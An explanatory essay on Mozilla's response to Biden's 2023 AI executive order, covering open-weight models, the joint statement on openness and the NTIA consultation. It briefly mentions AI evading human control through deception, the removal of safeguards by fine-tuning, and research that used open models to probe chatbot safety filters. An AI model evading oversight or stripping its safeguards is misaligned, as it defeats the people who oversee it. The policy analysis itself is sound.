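# Mozilla's Response to President Biden's 2023 Executive Order on AI

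## What the order said and what Mozilla stood for

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), which runs to about 20,000 words. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser, welcomed much of the order but objected to how it handled AI models that anyone can download. At about the same time, Mozilla published a joint statement arguing that openness makes AI safer. Its response to the order focused on a few provisions and drew on positions it had already taken that year in the debate over the European Union's AI law.

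### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the departments under him. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, an introduction for the US Congress, explains that the Constitution never mentions such orders and that no statute grants a general power to issue them. An order has the force of law only if the president's power to issue it comes from Article II of the Constitution or from Congress, and courts can check whether it does. In 1952 President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. A later president can also revoke an order without asking Congress, as President Trump did with Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025.

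Biden's order had limits. Agencies were to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress had to supply the money. It gave nobody the right to sue the government for ignoring it. Its definition of "agency" also left out independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Biden could only "encourage" those regulators to act, which weakened any part of the order that depended on them.

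### The reporting duty

Most of the order, then, consists of instructions from Biden to his own officials. Section 4.2 is the main exception. There he told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, within 90 days and on an ongoing basis, from companies that were building or intended to build a *dual-use foundation model*. By the order's definition this is a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which works across many contexts and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples:

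- helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets
- evading human control through deception

A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses, and it counts if someone could easily modify it to acquire the abilities.

A company in this position had to tell the government about its training plans and the security around them. It also had to disclose who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-teaming, meaning organised attempts to find a system's flaws and make it misbehave.

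It is hard to judge how dangerous a model will be before it exists, so the drafters used the amount of computation in its training instead. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. At the chip speed given in *The AI Executive Order*, a November 2023 note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, it would contain about 50,000 Nvidia H100 processors. The rule was meant for very large companies, and Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) gave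 OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as examples.

The duty rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023), section 4.2 most likely relies on Title VII of the act, under which the government can compel companies to provide information. Lawfare, a legal publication, contrasts this with Title I, the law's core power to compel. Morrison Foerster questioned whether even the disclosures fell within the president's authority. The order required companies to inform the government, but it contained no licensing regime, under which developers would need government approval to build or release certain models.

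### Open weights, open source and the consultation

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A large model has many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to medicine or to a language with few speakers, but it can also remove the developer's safeguards. Once copies of the weights have spread, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

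An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Open-source AI is a stricter term borrowed from software, where it means that anyone may use, study, change and share the program. People disagree about how much a developer must release for an AI model to qualify. Mozilla's *Openness and AI* (2023) explains why. Open-source software is mostly a question of source code, but weights are not source code, and an AI developer can also release or withhold the training data, the training code and the software that runs the model. Someone with only the weights can use and modify a model but cannot inspect what went into it. The licence also matters, because one that forbids certain uses fails the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which is the conventional one for software.

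Section 4.6 of the order covers dual-use foundation models whose weights are "widely available", for instance because someone has posted them on the internet, though the order never uses the term "open source". Biden acknowledged there that publishing weights can do a lot for innovation, but warned that it can also endanger security, for example when someone strips out a model's safeguards. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult companies, academics and civil society and send the president a report with recommendations. The consultation was to cover the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits for research (including safety research), and the voluntary, regulatory or international measures that might manage both. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, handled the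 work.

Section 4.6 therefore restricted nobody, but it offered no protection against later restrictions, since the president could still receive a recommendation for strict controls. For an organisation that cared about open models, most of what mattered in the order was still undecided.

### Competition, rights, privacy and government use

On competition, section 5.3 told agencies that write AI policy to use their existing powers against collusion, dominant firms that disadvantage rivals, and concentrated control of key inputs. Earlier in the order, Biden listed these inputs as semiconductors, computing power, cloud storage and data. The FTC was the agency best placed to act on this, but it was among those he could only encourage to "consider" using their authority.

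The civil rights provisions in section 7 had more force because they mostly concerned departments under the president's direct control, though they created no new discrimination law. Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of existing anti-discrimination law where AI was involved, and to report within a year on AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons. The Department of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. The housing department had 180 days to publish guidance on tenant-screening software.

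Section 9 promoted privacy-enhancing technologies, methods that let people use data while limiting what it reveals about individuals. One is differential privacy, which lets an organisation publish facts about a group with a provable limit on what they reveal about any member. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had a year to write guidelines for judging such guarantees, and the National Science Foundation had 120 days to fund a research network on the technologies. The budget office was to examine the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers. The section placed no limit on what private companies may collect.

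Section 10 covered the government's own use of AI. It gave the budget office 150 days to issue guidance requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. These practices included testing for discrimination, giving notice and letting people appeal to a human. Biden also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright. To staff this work, he ordered a "national surge in AI talent", with a task force to track recruitment and a review, due within 60 days, of whether agencies needed faster hiring powers.

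### What the order meant for openness

The day after the signing, three computer scientists published an analysis of what all this would do to open AI. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, sorted the policies then under discussion into six categories:

- licensing and liability
- registration and reporting
- defending attack surfaces, which means protecting the likely targets of misuse (better screening by firms that sell synthetic DNA, for example)
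- transparency and auditing
- antitrust enforcement
- incentives for AI development

The order drew on all of them except licensing, and mainly for that reason they judged it good news, on balance, for people who favour openness. Licensing would let only approved organisations build and release the most advanced models. They argued that strict enough liability would have much the same effect, since a developer liable for every later use of its model cannot safely give up control of it by publishing the weights. They also doubted that licensing would work, because as training gets cheaper, more people can reach any given level of capability and stopping them takes more surveillance.

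They also criticized the order's "glaring absence" of transparency requirements. It included red-teaming but nothing on disclosing training data, usage or effects. They considered the reporting duty tolerable because every open model released up to then fell well below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the threshold could change, models could grow, and a government register of large training runs might lead to licensing. The duty also had an obvious gap, because anyone could cheaply fine-tune an open model to behave quite differently without having to register the result.

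Narayanan and colleagues were not neutral. They had long urged governments to defend attack surfaces and not restrict access to models, so they were bound to like an order that did much of the former. Still, the text supports the factual core of their reading. The order contains no licensing provision and no exemption for open models. They also welcomed a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data, but noted that it fell far short of public funding for open models that could compete with the best commercial ones.

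### Mozilla before October 2023

Mozilla is made up of the non-profit Mozilla Foundation and a company it owns, Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla has also helped create an open-source email program and programming language. By 2023 it had spent several years working on what it calls trustworthy AI, meaning AI that puts users' interests first and whose makers are open and accountable. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI funding principles*, Mozilla spent about $20 million a year on philanthropy and advocacy in this area. In November 2022 it added a $35 million venture fund for start-ups (Mozilla, 2024).

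Mozilla then entered the AI business itself. On 22 March 2023 it announced an initial $30 million investment in Mozilla.ai, a start-up that would build an independent open-source AI ecosystem outside the big technology companies (Mozilla, 2023). Mark Surman, the Foundation's president, became chair of the start-up's board. He and its managing director made their case in a commentary, *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers* (Surman and Draief, 2023). They argued that the large cloud companies had supplied the computing power and much of the money behind most new AI models, and were now trying to lock up the infrastructure everybody else would need. Their remedies included open-source tools and publicly funded research clouds, and the order's research resource was meant to pilot roughly that kind of cloud.

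Mozilla had a financial stake in rules on open AI, and the man who spoke for the Foundation on policy also chaired Mozilla.ai, the start-up that stood to gain. This deserves some weight, but probably not much, because Mozilla's commitment to open source was decades older than Mozilla.ai. The start-up first planned to build a "trust layer" on top of existing language models, so the reporting duty would hardly have affected it. Its interest was more indirect, since it needed other developers to keep releasing models it could build on.

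Mozilla had already been calling for AI regulation. In April 2023 one of its researchers, Maximilian Gahntz, helped lead a brief on the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. The European Commission's original proposal put its main duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT has no fixed use, so its developer would have largely escaped those duties. In the brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) called for duties on the original developers across the whole life of the product. They argued that bias and leaked personal data come from choices made in training, and that the firms that later adapt a model lack the access and resources to fix them. They also opposed a proposed exception that would let a developer avoid the duties by stating in its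 instructions that high-risk uses were excluded. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* counted 57 further signatories and quoted Surman calling for the law to cover general-purpose systems.

Open Future, a European group that campaigns for openness, noted in *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) that the brief had no separate considerations on open source. A second note with the same date, Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023), describes a letter in which eight organisations asked the European Parliament to extend the draft's open-source exemption to general-purpose models, except in commercial and high-risk use. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, contributed to both documents. Mozilla is not among the letter's listed senders.

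Mozilla filled the gap on 9 August with *Openness and AI*. It endorsed a later paper from the open-source coalition and asked for obligations proportionate to what volunteer communities can manage. But it said that only releases under licences meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition should qualify for special treatment, and that the law should state the minimum set of components a developer must publish. Mozilla warned that companies could use vague claims of openness to avoid scrutiny, and pointed out that well-funded firms such as Meta had released some of the most widely used open models, in some cases to make money from them.

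The two positions are compatible, but not perfectly. In April Mozilla's side held that duties belong with the original developer because firms further down the chain cannot look inside the model. In August Mozilla argued that open developers could have lighter duties because those firms can test published weights and check published data themselves. Openness answers the April concern about access but does much less for the one about resources, since a small company that downloads a model still needs the staff and machines to examine it. Mozilla partly conceded this in a parenthesis, writing that anyone could deploy an open model if they had "sufficient computing resources to do so".

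## What Mozilla praised and criticised in the order

Mozilla does not seem to have issued a formal statement when Biden signed the order. In January 2024 it published a timeline of its AI work, which summarised its response as "Welcoming the order but pointing out gaps regarding open-source AI". According to that entry, Mark Surman, the Foundation's president, had spoken to Gizmodo and to FedScoop, a news site about technology in the federal government. The record of Mozilla's response is therefore press comments, a blog post from the week after the signing, and whatever Surman told the Senate the day after the post.

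Gizmodo's *Biden Issues Nation's First AI Executive Order* quoted two sentences that Surman had sent by email. "I do wish we had seen something on open source and open science," he wrote, adding that openness and transparency were key to making AI benefit most of humanity, not just serve profitable uses. The FedScoop interview on 31 October covered much more.

Mozilla was on good terms with the administration at the time, which may help explain why its criticism was mild. In early November it joined nine other foundations in a $200 million commitment to trustworthy AI, which they announced with Vice President Kamala Harris.

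### Purchasing, staff and the next president

Surman told FedScoop that he liked how concrete the order was, and he praised its treatment of privacy and competition. His main suggestion was that the government should use its purchasing to create a market for privacy-enhancing technologies and to favour open source.

Homomorphic encryption, which the order includes in its definition of privacy-enhancing technologies, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it but takes far more computation than working on the plain data. A company that may lawfully collect the plain data has little reason to pay for this, so the government might need to create a market. If federal contracts required such protections, suppliers would have at least one large customer and could then sell the same tools to others.

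Two sections of Biden's order came close to giving preference to vendors that protect privacy or publish their code, but neither did. Section 9 funded research on privacy-enhancing technologies and helped agencies evaluate them. Section 10 directed the budget office to apply its minimum practices to AI that agencies buy, and directed the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, to make AI services easier to purchase. One provision may have worked against open source. It called for generative AI products, starting with chat interfaces, coding tools and image generators, to get priority in FedRAMP, the government's security approval process for cloud services. This helps companies that sell access to a model over the internet, but not models that an agency could download and run on its own machines.

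The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) also saw purchasing as a way to influence the private sector. It worried mainly about the AI systems that agencies already buy and use to make decisions about people, so it wanted strict procurement rules. Surman's proposal was more about creating demand for products that barely had a market.

Surman also doubted, with good reason, that the government could find the staff to carry out the order. As Narayanan and colleagues pointed out, a 2020 executive order had asked agencies for something much easier, a published inventory of how they used AI, and three years later compliance was still uneven and inadequate. Surman's other doubt was about how long an executive order would last, and this one lasted less than fifteen months.

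### Was the order "silent" on open source?

Surman's sharpest criticism in the FedScoop interview was that the order was "silent on the role of open source in AI". This is literally true, since the official text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), never uses the term "open source". But section 4.6 set up a consultation on the benefits and risks of open-weight models, so readers would be misled if they took Surman to mean that the order ignored open models.

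Timing is probably part of the explanation. The White House released a fact sheet on the morning of 30 October and the full text only that evening. Gizmodo added its experts' comments at 4:45 that afternoon, so Surman probably wrote his email without seeing the text, although Gizmodo had obtained a copy. When he spoke to FedScoop, the text had been public for less than a day. But Narayanan and colleagues found the consultation with no more time than that.

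A better defence of Surman is that promoting open source and regulating open weights are different subjects. Section 4.6 applies only to dual-use foundation models, so it doesn't cover small open models, open datasets or software tools. The order contains no instruction for any agency to fund, buy or publish open-source AI. Closed models are even the normal case under the reporting duty, since companies must describe how they protect their weights, which makes little sense for a developer who has posted them online. Openness comes up almost entirely as something that might make a dangerous model more dangerous, or might have benefits that outweigh the danger.

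The order did not address promoting open source, but it did address open weights. The technology newsletter Platformer similarly wrote in *Biden seeks to rein in AI* that the order "sidesteps questions around open-source AI development". It also mentioned critics who worry that open-source AI could lead to more misuse, and the same gap could bother them too. Surman's emailed complaint to Gizmodo is harder to defend because he also asked for "something" on open science, and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource surely counts.

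### "A Third Way on AI"

On 7 November, Surman and the researcher Camille François published Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*, in which they warmly welcomed the consultation and said it created a process for developing the "nuanced, well-informed approaches we need". They described its subject as "in essence, open-source foundation models", but did not mention that a week earlier Surman had called the order silent on open source.

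These two statements are hard to reconcile. Surman was wrong on 31 October if models with public weights are in essence open source, because the order had a whole section on them. If open source requires more than public weights, he was right, but the post's description is too loose. Mozilla's August paper supports the stricter reading, since it made special treatment depend on the licence. Surman and François were writing for a general audience and may have wanted a familiar term, but a rule on open models would have to get this distinction right.

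The post's title refers to a path between "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear". Surman and François argued that researchers, foundations and activists had followed this path for years, and that many of these groups' ideas had made it into the order. They then described regulation, open markets and open source as three levers for governing AI.

Mozilla wanted regulation that protects people from harm and holds companies accountable when they cause it. It praised the order for addressing present harms while leaving room to study more speculative ones. It was less happy with the British government's AI Safety Summit, held the week before Mozilla responded, where it saw too much faith in self-regulation and some support for licensing large language models. Mozilla also credited the order with acknowledging that the US lacks a comprehensive privacy law, but the order contains no such acknowledgement.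 Biden called on Congress to pass a privacy law when he announced the order, and EPIC correctly attributed the call to that announcement.

On open markets, Surman and François argued that a few companies in a few places make most of the decisions about AI, and that competition would spread this power. They were pleased that the order called on the Federal Trade Commission to promote competition, although it only encouraged the agency to do so. They also wanted rules the order didn't offer, which would bind dominant firms in advance, like those in a bill then before the British Parliament. Competition law usually punishes such firms after they have done something wrong. Surman and François feared that waiting would repeat the previous decade, in which social media companies bought up or shut down their competitors. They noted that Google already owned DeepMind and had invested in Anthropic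 along with Amazon, while Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

Open source comes third because the second lever partly depends on it. A small company cannot compete if it has to rent the basic technology from its competitors. Surman and François pointed to Linux and Firefox, which had used open-source technology to compete in the early days of the web. They also argued that open models let governments and public-interest groups look for bias and security flaws. They accepted that open source does not solve every problem and that companies can use it to consolidate their power.

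The weakest part of the post is its answer to the worry about misuse. Surman and François said internet history shows that proprietary technologies are "just as likely to be abused". Even if that is true, it does not address the problem in section 4.6. The developer of a closed model can cut off an abusive user or repair a failed safeguard, but the developer of an open model can do neither for copies already downloaded. We can learn little from browsers and operating systems about how serious that difference is. The joint statement, which both had signed, addressed the safety argument more directly.

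### What Surman told the Senate

The next day Surman took part in a forum on privacy and liability, one of several on AI that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was holding with other senators. His written submission, *AI Insight Forum* (Surman, 2023), never mentions the executive order, so it is not strictly a response to it, but it is the fullest account of what Mozilla wanted in the same fortnight. Its audience also mattered, because Congress could pass laws that the next president could not revoke alone.

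He made four recommendations: encourage openness and transparency, distribute liability fairly, make privacy the default, and invest in privacy-enhancing technologies.

To show why liability is difficult, Surman imagined a mental health company that fine-tunes a leading AI lab's model and offers it to patients as a chatbot, which then gives harmful advice. He thought whether the lab or the company was responsible depended on where the fault came from and who could best have prevented it. As Mozilla's side had argued in April about the EU's AI Act, the original developer is usually better placed to fix problems that come from training, such as bias or a tendency to make things up. Other problems arise from how the model is used. He therefore told senators to be sceptical of anyone who wanted to regulate only the companies that deploy AI. He wanted a process for discovering harm, tracing its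 cause and holding the responsible party accountable for fixing it.

Liability creates a difficulty for open models. Narayanan and colleagues feared that it would stop developers from publishing weights, and thought it much easier to justify for products that use AI than for the underlying models. Mozilla had cited two of these researchers against licensing only the day before. Surman disagreed with them on liability, but tried to protect open source through proportionality. He argued that the law should not paralyse community projects with fear of lawsuits, and that a small non-profit is in a different position from a large company that releases open models as part of its business strategy.

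That sounds fair, but it may do little to protect start-ups and non-profits. If liability made a company like Meta stop releasing models, those that build on its models would suffer even if the law treated them gently. Surman did not say how much liability a large developer of open models should bear.

Surman was clearer about licensing. He wrote that a restrictive regime would "heavily tilt the odds" against start-ups, smaller companies and open-source developers, and would make a few dominant firms the gatekeepers of AI. But he accepted that open-source developers should face oversight and binding rules, and wrote that making every project meet "minimum criteria of responsible release" was different from effectively banning open source. It is different, because a developer that meets published conditions does not have to wait for permission. But Surman did not list the criteria or say who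 would check them. If they included safeguards that users could not remove, no open-weight model could meet them, which would amount to the ban he opposed.

He also argued that open models make closed ones easier to audit. He cited researchers who had used open-source AI to develop a way of testing the safety filters of language models, including those of popular commercial chatbots. The example shows both the value and the risk of research that open models make possible, since by Surman's own account the work also revealed a potential way to attack those chatbots.

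On privacy, Mozilla asked Congress to pass a federal law and endorsed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, an existing bill. Until a law passed, it wanted the Federal Trade Commission to continue with its own rules on commercial surveillance. It contrasted the US with Europe, where companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to obtain personal data for training AI. Most of the US had no such requirement, and the order could not create one. Mozilla also wanted public money for techniques such as training models on people's own devices, so that their data never has to leave those devices.

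Mozilla regularly called for binding rules. On a petition page, it described the order, the British summit and a voluntary code from the G7 countries as a "promising start" and asked for more binding rules to follow. The table shows Mozilla's position on the main parts of the order.

| Provision | Mozilla's verdict | What Mozilla wanted added |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy (section 9) | Praised | A federal privacy law, FTC rules in the meantime, and public funding and purchasing for privacy-enhancing technologies |
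| Competition (section 5.3) | Praised | Enforcement now, and advance rules for dominant firms |
| Present harms and civil rights (mainly section 7) | Encouraging | Binding rules and ways to hold companies to account |
| Consultation on open weights (section 4.6) | Called the order "silent" on open source, then welcomed the consultation | Active support for open source |
| Government use of AI (section 10) | Saw a chance to shape the market | Purchasing that favours open source |
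| Recruitment (section 10.2) | Doubtful about staffing | More money for public research and technical staff |

### How others reacted

Most digital rights groups cared about other parts of the order. EPIC praised its measures against algorithmic discrimination and its review of the data that agencies buy from brokers. Access Now's *White House Executive Order on AI* welcomed it as a step forward on civil rights, and asked Congress for a privacy law and for bans on certain uses of facial recognition and other biometric technology. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2023) highlighted the investment in privacy-enhancing technologies, as Surman had. None of the three mentioned open source. Mozilla was one of many groups to raise privacy and said little about it that the others did not. Its contribution was to connect privacy and competition to open source. Mozilla was also gentler than some campaigners.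 Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told Gizmodo that many forms of AI should not be on the market at all, and called many of the proposals "regulatory theater".

The investors and founders who wrote to Biden cared about open source. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organised the letter, and the Press Herald named some of the signatories: Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". Le's *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI* dates the letter to 3 November. The signatories feared that the definition of a dual-use foundation model was so broad that small companies would face heavy reporting duties. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, also argued that reporting would make new technology slower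 and more expensive to develop.

The definition is broad, but the computing thresholds made the duty much narrower for the time being. The letter was more convincing as a warning about what the Commerce Department might do next than as a complaint about what Biden had done.

Mozilla agreed with the investors that large AI companies might use regulation to shut out their rivals. The fear was reasonable, since Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, had told Congress that he supported licensing by an independent government body. Mozilla had also named Mistral among the organisations whose open models could increase competition. But Mozilla and the investors disagreed about what the government should do. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the investment firm, later told Axios (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly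 obviously regulatory capture". Surman wanted more binding rules, including some for open-source developers. Neither his post with François nor his Senate submission objected to the reporting duty, which had troubled the investors most.

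## The joint statement on AI safety and openness

Mozilla coordinated the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* with Columbia University and published it just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The statement carries no date, but it almost certainly came out on 30 or 31 October, the day Biden signed the order or the day after. Mozilla's timeline places it in October, and on Tuesday 7 November Surman and François wrote in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* that they had signed it "last week".

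The statement was not a reply to Biden's order. Its text mentions neither the order nor the summit, but the timeline places it "ahead of the Summit" and lists the order separately. The organisers also had to collect the first signatures, so they probably settled the wording before the White House released the order's full text. Mozilla also co-signed a letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, complaining about the lack of civil society groups at the summit.

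### The argument

The statement has fewer than 400 words. The signatories begin by accepting that open models carry risks, since malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They reply that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have made technology safer "time and time again". It is therefore "naive at best, dangerous at worst", they write, to think that tight proprietary control of foundational models is the only way to protect society. They add that hasty regulation of the wrong kind can concentrate power and hurt competition, while open models can inform the debate and improve policy. They end by calling for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, with three aims:

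- a faster understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms, through independent research and shared knowledge
- more public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems
- lower barriers for newcomers who want to build responsible AI

They do not say who should pay, but they call openness a global priority in AI governance, so governments are the obvious audience.

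The statement says that proprietary control isn't the only path to safety. Its closing line makes a bolder claim, calling openness "an antidote, not a poison". The argument supports the first claim much better than the second, because someone could accept every step and still think that publishing a particular model's weights was a bad idea. The first two aims also don't depend on publishing the weights of the most powerful models, since a developer can give outside researchers controlled access and a regulator can use open-source tools to monitor a closed system.

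The signatories were also vague about what they were defending. Mozilla had set a licence test for openness in its August paper, but the signatories noted only that people were still debating what "open" means, and said the debate should speed everyone up. They also did not say which regulation would be the wrong kind, though Surman and François named licensing a week later.

### Who signed

About 70 people had signed the statement at launch, according to the news site DistilINFO. A week later, Surman and François reported more than 1,500 signatures, and the total eventually reached at least 1,821.

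Some signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau worked for Meta, and three others, including Arthur Mensch, worked for Mistral. Mensch also signed the investors' letter against the order, and someone from Andreessen Horowitz, which organised that letter, signed the joint statement. In the same week, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Eight of the first 82 signatories gave Mozilla or its venture fund as their affiliation, and three more came from companies in the fund's portfolio.

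But the list also includes people who had spent years criticising large AI companies, among them Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who co-wrote the April brief on the EU's AI Act. Brett Solomon of Access Now signed, although his organisation's response to the order had not mentioned open source. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa also signed, along with two serving ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan.

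The statement is good evidence that concern about a few companies controlling AI reached well beyond those who stood to profit from open models. It gave policymakers very little guidance on whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, because the signatories said openly that they disagreed about how to manage and release open-source AI. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) later described the range of opinion among advocates of openness. Some wanted developers to release models in stages, some cared more about other parts of the technology, and some wanted everything to be as open as possible.

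### Weights that nobody can recall

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) had already made the strongest case against the statement's bolder claim. The paper agreed that open source had brought large net benefits in software and in most AI up to then, and said that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. It warned that more capable models, which it expected soon, might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

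They argued that with such a model, it matters far more that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards. A safety test on the original model also reveals little about what people will do with altered versions.

Supporters of openness often answer by pointing to software, where many people find bugs and volunteers fix them, but Seger and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that this carries over to AI models. Flaws in a model take a lot of time and money to study, and often have no straightforward fix. Publication also reveals weaknesses that attackers would otherwise have struggled to find. If the developer produces a safer version, nobody has to install it, and people misusing the old one have good reason to keep it. This is a serious problem for the joint statement, because its claim about public scrutiny rests on the history of earlier technologies.

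Still, Seger and colleagues never said that proprietary control was the only path to safety, which was the view that the joint statement attacked. They said that some models would be too risky to open "at least initially", and suggested staged release and special access for researchers and auditors. One could sign the statement and agree with most of their paper. However, they included licensing, which Mozilla firmly opposed, among the measures that governments might need.

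### Marginal risk

The signatories' answer, that closed technology is dangerous too, is incomplete. If both open and closed models carry risks, we need to know how much risk publishing a model's weights adds. This added risk is called the marginal risk, and *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) asked policymakers to concentrate on it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) then turned the idea into a method. At least nine of its 25 authors had signed the joint statement, and the paper is probably the best defence of the statement, although it is far more cautious.

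The method has six steps. For scam emails, the analyst first specifies who would send them and how, then describes how common such scams already are and what defences exist, such as spam filters. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models make the problem worse. The analyst then considers how easily defenders could adapt, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. Skipping the early steps can make a risk look bigger than it is. For example, an open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but this adds little risk if people can find the same information with a web search.

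Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated tools that find flaws in software, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones as well. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already used open models to make vast numbers of these images, and the models could run on an ordinary laptop, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading.

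The second result matters because it comes from people sympathetic to openness, and it contradicts any general claim that openness is an antidote. Kapoor and colleagues also agreed with their opponents that release is irreversible. They disputed how much harm would follow, which they thought depended on the type of misuse.

I̶t̶

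## What Mozilla did as the order was carried out and revoked

NTIA opened the consultation on open-weight models in February 2024, giving Mozilla its first chance to turn the joint statement's general claims into advice the government had requested. Mozilla was noticeably more careful here than in the joint statement.

### The consultation on open weights

On 25 March, two days before the deadline for comments, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, sent Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo a letter titled *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). It was signed by 23 organisations and 24 academics. The organisations ranged from the National Fair Housing Alliance to the free-market R Street Institute. None was a commercial AI developer, although Joelle Pineau of Meta signed as a McGill University academic.

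The signatories asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk and to target any measures at specific, well-defined risks. They conceded that "there are some situations where openness may exacerbate risks from AI", a much more cautious position than calling openness an antidote. They also wanted better indicators of danger than the amount of computation used in training, and asked Raimondo to involve the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science, not just national security.

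The signatories mainly feared export controls. A senior Commerce official had said in December 2023 that his team was discussing controls on large language models. Since anyone abroad can download weights from the internet, a control on exporting them would work much like a ban on publishing them. The signatories argued that broad controls would hold back research and might be impossible to enforce. They also argued that such controls might violate the First Amendment, because American courts had treated encryption source code as protected speech. The First Amendment argument is uncertain. One court protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that reasoning is much harder to apply to model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

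When Mozilla (2024) announced the letter, it summarised one demand as "Policy should focus more on AI applications, not models". This fits poorly with Mozilla's earlier positions. In April 2023 Mozilla's side wanted the EU to put duties on the original developers of general-purpose models, and in November Surman told senators to be sceptical of anyone who wanted to regulate only the companies that deploy AI. The letter is easier to defend than the summary, because it opposes restrictions on publishing weights and doesn't rule out other duties for developers. The announcement also accused leading AI companies of using fears of misuse to hide "a clear agenda to stifle competition". Some of them may well have had that motive, but the fears could still have been justified.

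Mozilla filed its own comments two days later. It argued that openness helps competition, science and independent oversight, and warned that rash decisions "may cause irreparable damage" to open-source AI. Its concern was that the developer community might not recover from a bad law. Seger and colleagues also feared an irreversible mistake, the release of a dangerous model that nobody could recall.

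NTIA received 332 comments and published its report on 30 July. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered three options: restrict open weights, monitor them while building the capacity to act, or accept and even promote openness. NTIA chose monitoring. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and added that a ban would make that evidence harder to gather.

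NTIA told the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks of open weights clearly outweighed the benefits. Possible actions included restricting access to weights and requiring licences before release. The evidence would include the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. The runway matters because a restriction does little good once an open model has the ability. Closed models give early warning of what open ones will be able to do, so NTIA wanted audits of some closed models, compulsory where the law allowed.

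NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks, and that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after somebody had released a dangerous model.

In *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, Mozilla welcomed the recommendation against restrictions and supported the monitoring. But Mozilla had also wanted government support for open models. When Biden signed the order, Surman had asked for procurement rules that favour them, and NTIA had listed such rules, along with subsidies, under the option it rejected. Mozilla repeated its request for public investment in open-source AI.

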